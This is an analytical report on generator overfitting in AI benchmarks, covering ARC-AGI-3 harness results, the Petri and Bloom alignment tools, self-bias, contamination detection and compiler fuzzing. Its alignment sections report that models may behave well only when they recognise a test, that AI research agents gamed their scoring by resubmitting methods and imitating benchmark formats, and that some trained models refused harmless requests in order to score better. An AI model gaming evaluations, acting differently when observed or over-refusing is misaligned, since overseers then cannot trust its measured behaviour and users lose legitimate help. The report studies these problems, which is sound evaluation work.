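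At release, Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games, at 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.16%. Then, on 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for that model with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. The table shows the scores on the semi-private games in percent.

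| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing long conversations had tripled Sol's scores. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but the foundation's own figures for Astra support it.

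Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that many researchers attribute Astra's top score to this special harness. That fairly describes the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%, since both scores come from the same model. But the gap is poor evidence of overfitting, because the Provider Adapter manages memory, which is useful in any long task, and the foundation describes no game strategies in it.

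Other harness results are harder to assess. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for Opus 5 with the company's own toolkit, which it is promoting. The company reported the score itself. Until the foundation confirms such a result on hidden games, the score is weak evidence about fitting, because a perfect score on the public games requires no skill.

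Astra was tested on hidden games, so it can't have earned its results by memorising the 25 public ones. There is a small risk of leaks, because the foundation has to send the semi-private games to the companies' servers to test their models. The larger uncertainty is whether OpenAI trained Astra on generated games of the same type. The foundation reports no test of this, and the scores of 62.7% and 99.9% can't show whether it happened.

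The number of moves doesn't settle the question either. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes praise from the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, for how efficiently the model learns to play new games. Efficient learning may explain the low move counts, but practice on thousands of similar games would also reduce them, and the people in the comparison were members of the general public who had never seen an ARC-AGI-3 game.

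If Astra did train on lookalikes, and the hidden games are as different from the public ones as the foundation says, the lookalikes must have covered a wide range. The skill Astra gained from them would then extend at least to many small puzzle games with fixed rules. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, partly because the games have definite goals and always respond to the same move in the same way.

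## What changes when a language model writes the items?

A language model can write test items with far more varied wording than a template allows, but nobody can list everything it might produce, and often no program can check the answers. The usual pipeline starts with a short description of an ability or behaviour. One model writes items to elicit it, or tries to elicit it in conversation with the model being tested. A filter then discards unsuitable items, and a judge, usually another language model, scores the responses.

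Language models now write the items for many *alignment evaluations*, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it deceives or flatters people. Such behaviour depends on the situation, so evaluators need many situations, which take people a long time to write.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has released two tools for this. *Petri* (2025) introduced one of them and reported a first run on 14 models with 111 short instructions. An "auditor" model turns each instruction into a scenario and simulates its users and tools over several turns, and a judge scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

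*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes the other tool, which measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. Bloom interprets a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios, simulates the user and the tools, and scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. Gupta and colleagues call Bloom's configuration file a seed, but unlike an ordinary generator's seed, it normally produces different scenarios each time it is run.

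Someone who reads the cooking template can work out everything it can produce, but Bloom's possible scenarios and their probabilities depend on the model that writes them. Gupta and colleagues changed the model that wrote a set of political questions. GPT-5's questions were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned towards the Democrats more than any other model's. The model that runs the conversation also affects the results. One test was designed to detect a model that becomes increasingly cheerful during a conversation. With most models running the conversations, the cheerful model scored about 6 points above an ordinary model, but with GPT-5 the difference was only 1 point.

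### Many items, few ideas

A model that writes hundreds of items may repeat the same few patterns, even when the prompt asks for variety. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured this with translation tests in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write 200 texts in each of several languages and to vary the topic, length and style. They then compared each text with its five closest matches, using a score based on shared sequences of characters.

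In Bemba, a language spoken mainly in Zambia, texts by the same model scored 36 to 39 and texts by different models scored 32 to 36, although the topics differed. All three models used a less varied vocabulary than human writers. About 22% of Gemini's texts contained at least ten repeated four-word sequences. The effect was much weaker in English, in which the models are far more proficient.

Most alignment scenarios are probably in English, so repetitive wording may be a minor problem for them. But a hundred differently worded scenarios can still share a few plots. Suppose a model could produce 1,000 plots but uses ten favourites half of the time. Two random scenarios would then have the same plot about 2.5% of the time, the same rate as with only 40 equally likely plots. About half of any further samples from this model would also use the favourites.

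Bloom's diversity setting makes part of this visible. At a setting of 0.2, a suite of 50 scenarios consists of ten distinct ones and four variations on each. With the variances assumed earlier for templates (0.09 between scenarios and 0.09 within them), the standard error is 10.4 points, compared with 6.0 for 50 distinct scenarios. Gupta and colleagues generated six suites at different settings and had a model rate the diversity of each, and the ratings followed the settings closely. So the model can detect near-copies, but its ratings don't measure how many important situations are missing from all six suites.

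### Models that do well on their own tests

Xu and colleagues also had each model translate all the texts into English and judge the translations. The table shows each model's average rank on each model's test, over four source languages. A rank of 1 is best, and translations could tie.

| Test written and judged by | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.53 | 1.56 |
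| GPT-4.1 | 1.51 | 1.22 | 1.78 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.12 |

Every model came first on its own test. Xu and colleagues define *self-bias* as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank it gets from the others. For Claude, this is

1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78) / 2 = −0.55,

and for Gemini and GPT-4.1 it is −0.26 and −0.29. The measure treats the other two models as the standard, and they may have biases of their own.

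Writing the test alone seems to create some self-bias. When an independent scoring program replaced the judges, self-bias was −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and judging compound. This fits Claude's results, but GPT-4.1 had a self-bias of −0.44 when it only judged translations of human-written texts, which is stronger than when it both wrote the test and judged the translations.

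One reason a test can favor the model that wrote it is that the model may avoid what it can't do. When Gemini had to write a reference translation along with each Bemba text, the translations' error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7, which suggests that it chose easier texts. Such a test leaves out what its author is weak at, so it inflates the author's score more than other models' scores.

Repetitive writing is another cause of self-bias. Xu and colleagues selected the 50 most varied and the 50 least varied of each model's 200 texts and scored both sets with the independent program. The self-bias was smaller on the varied texts for all three models and disappeared for Claude.

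They also report that self-bias is close to zero in languages the models handle well. On open-ended prompts in English, it was −0.02 for Gemini and 0.01 for Claude, but −0.21 for GPT-4.1, about the same as its −0.22 in Bemba, so using English does not guarantee a small bias. The bias matters less when the models being compared differ greatly in quality. For example, the three strong models ranked three weaker ones in mostly the same order.

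Bloom's published comparison of 16 models used Claude Opus 4.1 to write, play and judge every scenario, and several of the 16 were Claude models. Familiar wording could help the Claude models, but they could also do worse if Opus 4.1 tends to write scenarios that trigger the tested behaviour in Claude models. The translation results can't show which effect is larger in a test of behaviour.

### Faulty items that pass the filter

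A model can write a question that has a wrong answer or no single right answer, and a second model may miss the error. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, Claude Opus 4.6 accepted three times as many of its own irrelevant clauses as GPT-5.5 did, though Opus may be a more lenient judge in general.

*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) warns that scoring or filtering with language models introduces biases specific to those models. This is a particular problem when the model that writes the items and the model that filters them make the same mistakes. Suppose 20% of the items are faulty and the filter wrongly discards 10% of the good ones. If the filter catches 80% of the faulty items, about 5% of the remaining items are faulty. If it catches only 40% because it shares the writing model's mistakes, about 14% are faulty.

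Tests of behaviour usually have no answer key, so a wrong result may come from a scenario that doesn't test the behaviour or a judge that misreads the conversation. Bloom's judge can also rate how unrealistic or invalid a scenario is, and evaluators can discard conversations rated 7 or higher for these faults. Gupta and colleagues recommend against using Bloom where correctness is objective, such as whether code works, because the judge may not be able to determine correctness.

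To check the judge, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared 11 models' judgements with these labels. Opus 4.1 agreed best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.86 runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers acknowledge that these two models probably did best partly because the judge's instructions had been refined using the two models' mistakes. The agreement is good enough for the judge to be useful in assessing what happened in a conversation, but it doesn't measure whether the scenario was a sensible one to test.

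In a test of the whole Bloom pipeline, a model was instructed to show one of ten odd behaviours, such as flattery or defending the moral worth of objects. Bloom ran 50 conversations with the instructed model and 50 with an ordinary one, and hid the instruction from the judge. Bloom clearly separated the two models for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as much as the instructed one. This is an easy test, because the instructed model and Bloom worked from the same description of the behaviour. A developer usually wants to find behaviour that nobody has described to the model.

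### Recognising a test

A system can overfit to a generator's recognisable style. In an alignment evaluation, it may then behave well only when the conversation looks like a test. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score on Petri, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but that Sonnet 4.5's tendency to speculate about whether it was being tested complicated the comparison. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, one model's rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version during reinforcement learning.

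Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the test conversations, the measured rate is 4%. An evaluator might discard the conversations in which the model says it suspects a test. If those make up 20% of the test conversations, the rate among the rest is 5%, still only half the true figure, because the filter misses the conversations in which the model recognises the test without saying so.

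A more direct method is to ask models to classify transcripts. Needham's group showed models transcripts from evaluations and from real use and asked which were which. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro could often distinguish them, particularly with alignment evaluations. This resembles the classifier check on the distance between generated and real items, except that the tested model is now the classifier. The result doesn't show that a model makes this distinction without being asked, or that it behaves differently if it does.

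Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and new measures to make the tests more realistic. According to an unofficial summary, one of these measures is a classifier that flags implausible actions by the auditor. Ivanov, who has built similar tests, commented that Petri's measures work well against suspicion that models express, but less well when he checks the transcripts with Needham's method. He gives no figures, so his comment is only weak evidence that the two ways of measuring realism can give different results.

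### Automated researchers and the tests they optimised

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026; not the Chens cited in earlier sections) made alignment tests the target of a search for better training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they used AI agents to look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, ran each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and used the scores to choose what to try next.

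The agents optimised three to five existing benchmarks for each behaviour. They knew the names of the benchmarks but couldn't see the test items. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score),

and the total was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method achieves half of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and 2% on a third, the geometric mean is 17%, while the ordinary average is 34%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets a total of zero. This makes it harder for an agent to win by fitting a single generator.

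Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark per behaviour hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Eight of them differ from the benchmarks the agents optimised for in their data or kind of task. The other two are separate parts of benchmarks the agents had optimised for, with unseen games for power seeking and questions on another regulation for privacy. Success on those two is only weak evidence that the improvement would carry over to another generator.

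Chen and colleagues also tested the methods with Petri, in which an auditor invented new scenarios for each behaviour and a judge scored the worst conduct in each conversation from 1 to 10, with lower scores better. They had used the hidden benchmarks, but not Petri, to choose among the leading methods. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every behaviour and length of conversation, and the methods also improved larger models.

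This is good evidence of transfer, because Petri's scenarios differ in format and content from the benchmarks. But the test isn't fully independent, because the researchers wrote Petri's instructions to bring out the same behaviour that the benchmarks measure. A mistaken idea of deception, for example, could affect both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also both auditor and judge, so any bias from combining those roles remains.

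Optimising several benchmarks seems to have been important. When a team of agents optimised only one benchmark for *prompt injection*, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its input, the best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two others for the same behaviour. Three larger teams each optimised one benchmark for refusing harmful requests, and all three improved on their own benchmark, but their average change on others was close to zero. These were new models trained by an automated search, and they showed the same pattern as the packing programs that had evolved on one kind of instance.

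Chen and colleagues also ran Petri on methods from different places in the agents' rankings. The table shows the average scores for two behaviours.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the gain on Petri came in the lower half of the ranking. One explanation is that progress beyond that point was increasingly specific to the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also suggest that such small models may have had little room left to improve, or that the gains continue too slowly to detect with four methods per behaviour. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but they give little reason to prefer the top method to an average one.

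The agents sometimes tried to exploit the scoring. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 proposed methods as cheating, though it may have missed others. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and in ten it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark's format. None of those ten methods reached the top three of its ranking.

The checks on general ability could also miss small losses, because they rejected a method only after a clear drop. The score for following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods. Each drop was within its margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

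In three other experiments, the agents optimised Petri itself. Teams worked for a week on two larger open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced their average Petri scores from 6.2 to 4.9 and from 6.5 to 4.3. The highest-scoring methods used a shortcut, which was to make the models refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this and written a check for it. For the smaller model, they rejected the best method overall, which scored 48, because it caused too many refusals. The best method they accepted scored 22. They also checked whether models became more likely to remark that they were being tested, but this check can't detect when a model recognises a test without saying so.

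The last experiment used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 found a set of some 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's alignment score on Petri to 65%. The released version scored 72%. Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison covers only the ten behaviours they studied. It also favours the agent's version, because the agent had tried more than 50 solutions against the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The result shows that an agent can quickly improve a strong model's Petri score with little data, but it is much weaker evidence that the two versions would behave similarly in other settings.

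In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a more general form of this problem. They argue that much alignment research is hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues chose behaviours that benchmarks can already measure, partly to avoid this difficulty. Their main experiments support using agents to search for methods when several different tests exist. For a behaviour with only one test, their results on single benchmarks suggest that the same search would mostly improve the score rather than the behaviour itself.

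## How can fitting to a generator be detected and limited?

An evaluator who suspects that a system has fitted her generator can predict its answers from surface features, hold out whole templates, search for the hardest instances, write a second generator, or collect human-written items. These tests are listed roughly in order of increasing effort. The first three use items from only one generator, so they can't reveal what it leaves out.

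### Predicting answers without solving the problems

The easiest test uses only the generator. The evaluator generates a few thousand instances, records simple properties such as length, number of rules and whether certain words appear, and trains a small classifier to predict the answer from them. If two answers are equally common and none of these properties helps predict them, the classifier scores about 50% on new instances. With 2,000 new instances the standard error is 1.1 points, so a score of 55% is clear evidence of a statistical feature. The fixed rule that scored 79.6% on JustLogic without chaining any premises was a test of this kind. An evaluator can also delete an essential part of each item, such as the premises, and fine-tune a language model on the rest. This may reveal features that the evaluator did not record.

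This test detects skewed answers and telltale wording, but it is of little use when there are many possible answers. In the cooking template with a total of 70 pieces, the best single guess is right about 3% of the time, yet a system can still fit the template by storing its formula. The test also can't show whether a system uses a feature. To find that out, the evaluator has to score the system separately on instances where the feature suggests the wrong answer.

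### Holding out whole templates

If a developer trains a system on some templates and tests it on others, the drop in score on the unseen templates shows how much the system learned about particular templates. New seeds can't show this, because they produce new instances of the same templates.

Educational testers have studied the same question in people. Frequent computer-based testing uses up questions quickly, so the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE graduate admission test, became interested in item variants, which are questions built from a common template. *An Analysis of Similarities in Item Functioning* (Scrams, Mislevy and Sheehan, 2002) examined variants as a way to meet the demand for new questions. But if practice on one variant helps with the next, test takers who have seen an earlier version have an advantage.

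Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless (2004), in *Transfer Between Variants of Quantitative Items*, gave 406 undergraduates different preliminary tests and then the same final test. Each group practised on close variants of different final questions, so every final question could be compared with results from people who had not practised a variant of it. Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless (2014), in *Transfer Between Variants of Quantitative Questions GRE*, report that practice on a question with the same mathematical structure seemed to help, while practice on one that only looked similar did not help in the same way. Even with two groups of 203, the difference between groups on a single question would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a small effect would be detectable only in an average over many questions.

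The same design works for AI systems. Suppose an untrained model scores 60% on two groups of templates, X and Y. The developer trains one copy on each group and tests both copies on both groups.

| | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 60% | 60% |
| Trained on X | 90% | 70% |
| Trained on Y | 68% | 91% |

The average gain is 9 points on templates a copy had not trained on. Training on the tested templates adds another 21.5 points on average. A test that changed only the seeds would have shown a gain of about 30 points, with no way to separate these two effects.

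A small effect in students sets no upper limit for models, because a student may meet a few variants of a question while a model can train on a million. Training a copy on each group also requires control over the training, which an outsider testing a commercial model doesn't have. Holding out templates doesn't detect fitting to features that all the templates share, such as never requiring rounding up.

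### Searching for the hardest instances

Random sampling easily misses rare failures. If a system fails on 1% of a template's instances, 50 random draws will contain no failure about 60% of the time. Mondorf and colleagues therefore search each template for the instances that a model finds hardest. They call the method *logic-preserving difficulty scaling* (LPDS) because every instance still needs the same solution steps.

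The search needs a measure of difficulty. A verifier only reports whether an answer is right, which gives the search no direction as long as the model keeps answering correctly. LPDS instead measures how far a response is from the model's usual correct working. Mondorf and colleagues collect 200 correct responses to other instances of the template. For each response, they average the model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. These averages have a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how they vary. If h is the average for a new response, its difficulty is

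D = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

D is the square of the *Mahalanobis distance*. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where correct responses vary little. For example, with two uncorrelated dimensions whose standard deviations are 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to D in the first dimension and 0.25 in the second.

To check the measure, Mondorf and colleagues generated 1,000 instances from each of 100 templates in GSM-Symbolic, and did the same for FinChain, a collection of finance templates, and EngTrace, which covers engineering. They compared Llama 3.1 8B's wrong and right responses to the same template. The wrong response had the larger distance 80% of the time on GSM-Symbolic, 74% on FinChain and 78% on EngTrace. For a measure of the model's own confidence, the figures were only 54% to 56%, little better than guessing. A simpler distance, which counts the changes needed to turn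 a response into the most similar correct one, did nearly as well as D, at 70% to 78%. It needs only the text of the responses, so an evaluator could use it on commercial models whose activations are hidden.

LPDS then runs a *beam search*, which keeps a small set of promising candidates and repeatedly modifies them:

1. Starting from one instance, change one blank at a time, keep the versions that satisfy the template's conditions, and add some random instances.
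2. Rank the new instances with a cheap estimate based on the question alone. For each instance in the current set, select 16, about 60% by rank and the rest at random.
3. Have the model answer the selected instances and calculate D for each response.
4. Keep the 16 instances with the largest D and start again, for 15 rounds in all.

The search can examine up to 15 × 16 × 16 = 3,840 instances per template. The cooking template has only 2,096 number settings, so an evaluator could try all of those instead. The search is worth its complexity for larger templates, or when names and objects matter too.

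After six rounds of the search on GSM-Symbolic, Llama 3.1 8B got none of the current instances right on the median template. The drops were smaller over all the instances examined. Llama 3.2 3B scored 17.6% below its result on the original GSM8K questions, compared with 9.7% below on the same number of random instances. For Qwen2.5 72B, the drops were 9.0% and 2.2%. Across all the models, Mondorf and colleagues report drops up to five times larger than under random sampling. Llama 3.1 70B was the most robust, with a drop of 2.3% under the search. All seven models are open models from 2024 with 3 to 72 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

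Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the drops come from superficial cues and possibly from contamination. Another explanation is that the search finds instances with harder arithmetic. In the examples they examined, responses at medium distances mostly contained small calculation errors, and only the most distant ones went badly wrong. Repeating the search with a calculator would help separate these causes. The search also chooses different instances for each model, so the scores measure fragility rather than average performance over the generator and are hard to compare between models.

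Mondorf and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to instances it had got wrong. They sorted the instances into thirds by distance and also tried mixtures. The table gives accuracy in percent on new instances from the search and on the 100 original questions.

| Training instances | Instances from the search | Original questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 86 |
| Easiest third | 72.9 | 79 |
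| Middle third | 81.1 | 88 |
| Hardest third | 83.0 | 86 |
| Random mixture | 86.2 | 88 |
| 20% easiest, 30% middle, 50% hardest | 88.2 | 91 |

They conclude that hard instances produce more consistent gains. On the hardest group of test instances, all of which the original model had failed, the model trained on hard instances scored 85.7% and the one trained on easy instances scored 36.8%. Overall, however, training on a random mixture of instances produced a better score than training on the hardest third. The model trained on easy instances solved 58% of the test instances that the original model had failed, but its overall score rose by only 3.6 points, so it must have begun to fail many that the original had solved.

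These gains are not evidence of transfer to new templates. Mondorf and colleagues write that they split the data by template, but the training set has 8,694 instances with at most 100 from each template, so it must cover at least 87 templates. The test set covers all 99, so most templates appear in both. The model trained on the hardest third gained 14 points on instances from the search and nothing on the original questions, as we would expect if it had fit to the generator. However, scores on the original questions started higher and had less room to improve. The best mixture gained five points on them, but with 100 questions that is a difference of only five answers.

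### Writing a second generator

A second generator for the same ability can measure generator-specific skill directly, but it takes more work because another team has to write it, preferably without seeing the first generator's code.

Suppose a developer improves a system while watching its score on generator A, and an evaluator later tests the old and new versions on generator B. This gives four scores, one for each version on each generator, and each score comes from 1,000 independent fresh instances.

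| Generator | Before | After | Gain, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 85% | 25 ± 3.8 points |
| B | 60% | 68% | 8 ± 4.2 points |

If A and B are equally hard and share no quirks, the gain on B measures the general improvement, and the remaining 17 points of the gain on A are specific to A. The squared standard errors of the two gains add up to 8.25, so the difference has a standard error of 2.9 points and a 95% margin of 5.6. The gain specific to A is therefore between about 11 and 23 points. About a third of the gain on A carried over to B, with a margin from 15% to 49%.

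These margins are too narrow if the instances come from templates. With 100 templates and ten instances of each, the template variance formula gave a standard error of about 3.1 points per score. The difference between the gains is then 17 ± 12 points and the gain on B is 8 ± 9, so it would be unclear whether the system had improved on B. Testing both versions on the same instances would narrow the margins.

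The assumption of equal difficulty can fail even when both scores start at 60%. Suppose B's verifier wrongly rejects every answer to 25% of its items. No system can then score above 75% on B, so a rise from 60% to 68% is 8 of the 15 available points, or 53%. On A, the system gained 25 of 40 points, or 62%. Most of the apparent fitting would come from B's faulty verifier. Testing companies have long treated the difficulty of variants as something to measure. In *Items by Design*, Enright, Morley and Sheehan (1999) varied the features of two families of word problems to see how the items' statistics changed and whether knowing this could reduce the number of people needed to try items out.

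An evaluator can do something similar by testing several systems whose developers used neither generator. If systems that score 60% and 85% on A also score about 60% and 85% on B, scores on the two are comparable in that range. If the stronger system scores only 70% on B, the new version's 68% on B is close to what you would expect from its 85% on A.

A and B may still produce similar problems and omit the same difficult cases, for example if the teams that wrote them both learned from GSM8K. Some of the 8 points would then also be specific to this style of problem, and the evaluator would overestimate the general gain. The evaluator could also underestimate the gain if the system needs a little practice with B's answer format before its score reflects what it has learned.

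### Comparing with human-written items

A set of human-written items can expose gaps that the designers of both generators overlooked, as the human levels did for the game Frogs. The set need not be large. Suppose the system scores about 60% on the generator, and the evaluator draws enough generated instances to treat this score as exact. She then needs about 190 human-written items for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, and about 750 for a 5-point difference.

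A model may score lower on human-written items because they are harder. Comparing an old and a new version of the model on both sets is more informative, because the difference in difficulty affects both versions. If the new version gains 25 points on generated items and 5 on human-written ones, the evaluator has good reason to suspect fitting to the generator, provided that both sets left similar room for improvement.

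Human authors have their own habits, so 190 items by one person may test only that person's style. Items written for another purpose, such as a school's own exams or questions from a company's customers, are a better sample of the target distribution. The set also loses its value if developers repeatedly use it to choose between versions.

### Looking for traces of training on variants

All of these tests compare scores. Another approach looks in a model's responses for signs that it has trained on rewritten test items. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DVD*, call such training *variant contamination*. Their definition includes variants with new numbers, so a model that has trained on a template counts as contaminated for every new instance of it.

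To detect contamination, Liang and colleagues sample 50 responses from the model to the same question. For each response, they add the log probabilities of the 20 least probable tokens and divide the sum by the response's length. The variance of these 50 numbers is the contamination score. They expect a contaminated model to switch between recalling a solution and working one out, which would make its responses vary more.

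If the model recalls a solution with probability π, and the two kinds of response have means μ₁ and μ₂ and the same variance σ², the total variance is

σ² + π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₂)².

With σ² = 1 and means two units apart, the variance doubles to 2 when the model recalls the solution half of the time. When it recalls the solution 95% of the time, the variance is only 1.19. On this theory, a model that has memorised an item almost perfectly has a variance close to that of a model that hasn't memorised it at all.

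To test the detector, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite questions from two benchmarks, Omni-MATH and SuperGPQA, and fine-tuned open models on the variants. For Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the detector gave a contaminated question a higher score than a clean one 67% to 77% of the time. Most other detectors were close to 50%, and several were below it on SuperGPQA. In one comparison, with the largest model on Omni-MATH, an older method did slightly better, although Liang and colleagues write that theirs did better throughout.

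A success rate of 75% isn't enough to identify individual contaminated questions reliably. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are contaminated, the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, and the evaluator sets the threshold so that it flags 5% of the clean questions. She will catch about 24 contaminated questions and wrongly flag 45 clean ones. The detector is more useful for comparing a whole group of questions with clean questions of the same kind, if she has them.

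Liang and colleagues list further limits. Open-ended questions produce varied responses even without contamination, and answer length and format affect the score. The method also needs many samples and token probabilities. They simulated contamination by fine-tuning on variants written by a language model, and contamination in real training data may look different. Detectors may also struggle with newer systems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that existing detectors can fall to near chance on reasoning models. Even a perfect detector would show only that a model had practised on variants, which can also teach the general skill. The small Oracle Performance Gap under reinforcement learning points to the same difficulty.

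### When random tests stop finding bugs

Software engineers have years of experience with generators that stop being informative. To find bugs in a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, testers give it random programs. They rarely need an answer key, because they can translate the same program with several compilers or settings, run the results and compare the outputs, and any disagreement points to a bug.

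*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs after three years of testing with a generator called Csmith. Eventually Csmith found hardly any new bugs in GCC and LLVM, two widely used compilers, but other methods still found many. In *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) conclude that a generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it away from parts of the compiler where bugs remain. Their new generator, YARPGen, found 83 bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's compiler over two years. They then rewrote it to produce loops, which the earlier version barely supported, and found another 120 bugs, 88 of them in GCC and LLVM (*YARPGen*, 2022).

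Coverage measurements can miss gaps in testing. LLVM's own tests ran 87.61% of its lines of code, and adding YARPGen's programs raised this only to 87.72%, although those programs exposed 62 bugs. Running a line once doesn't test it under all conditions. For the same reason, a list of the topics in a generated exam is weak evidence that the generator covers the ability being tested.

Livinskii and colleagues also found 11 bugs that developers had only partly fixed. The program in the original bug report now worked, but other programs still triggered the same bug. A partial fix like this is the compiler equivalent of memorising a test item, and new programs from the same generator were enough to reveal it. Finding the bugs that Csmith could not reach required a different generator.

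Varying how an existing generator samples is a remedy that takes less work. In *Swarm testing*, Groce, Zhang and colleagues (2012) had each configuration of a generator leave out some features of the language. A program that contains every feature has little room for each one, so it seldom tests any of them in depth. In Regehr's *Better Random Testing by Leaving Features Out*, Csmith included each of 19 features with a probability of one half. It found 104 distinct crash bugs in a week, compared with 73 for the usual settings.

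YARPGen goes further and redraws its own probabilities for each program. One program might use the smallest integer type for 85% of its variables and the next for 3%. To test this and similar measures, Livinskii and colleagues ran YARPGen for 72 hours with them and 72 hours without, and counted how often it triggered nine known crash bugs in LLVM. Four bugs appeared only with the measures, though two appeared just once. One bug appeared nearly five times as often without them. The researchers chose the nine from bugs YARPGen had already found and could trigger again, which probably favours the measures. Their advice to switch the measures off in some runs is sensible, since any single policy has its own biases.

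An evaluator could apply the same idea to SimpleLogic by drawing new typical numbers of facts, rules and conditions for each test. Guesses based on one relation between the number of rules and the answer would then be less reliable. This requires a generator with controllable factors, and a system can still fit the larger generator that the varied tests form together.

Testing a compiler differs from evaluating a model in two ways. Fixing a compiler bug properly improves the compiler for every program, so a generator that finds no more bugs has usually served its purpose, whereas a model can reach a near-perfect score through a shortcut without improving at anything else. Compiler testers also look for failures of any kind, while an evaluator usually wants an average over a target distribution, which deliberately unusual items distort. Some unusual failures do matter in practice. Projects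 such as Chromium and LibreOffice independently ran into about 10% of the LLVM bugs that YARPGen's creators reported, but only one of the 83 GCC bugs.

### Making a generator harder to fit

Adding templates is usually better than adding instances, as the template variance formula shows. It also reduces how much a model can gain by fitting to the generator. A trick that turns failure into success on one template adds 10 points to the score on a test with ten equally weighted templates, but only 1 point on a test with 100. Adding templates helps less when the same trick works on many of them, so new templates should differ in their solution steps and wording as well as in their stories.

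Keeping the generator secret prevents developers from training on its output directly. They can still imitate any examples the evaluator publishes, which is why the ARC Prize Foundation wanted the private games of ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones. Secrecy also doesn't prevent selection. If a developer submits 100 versions and keeps the best, then in the earlier selection model, half of that version's lead still comes from generator-specific skill, even though nobody has seen an item. Limiting submissions and rounding reported scores both help.

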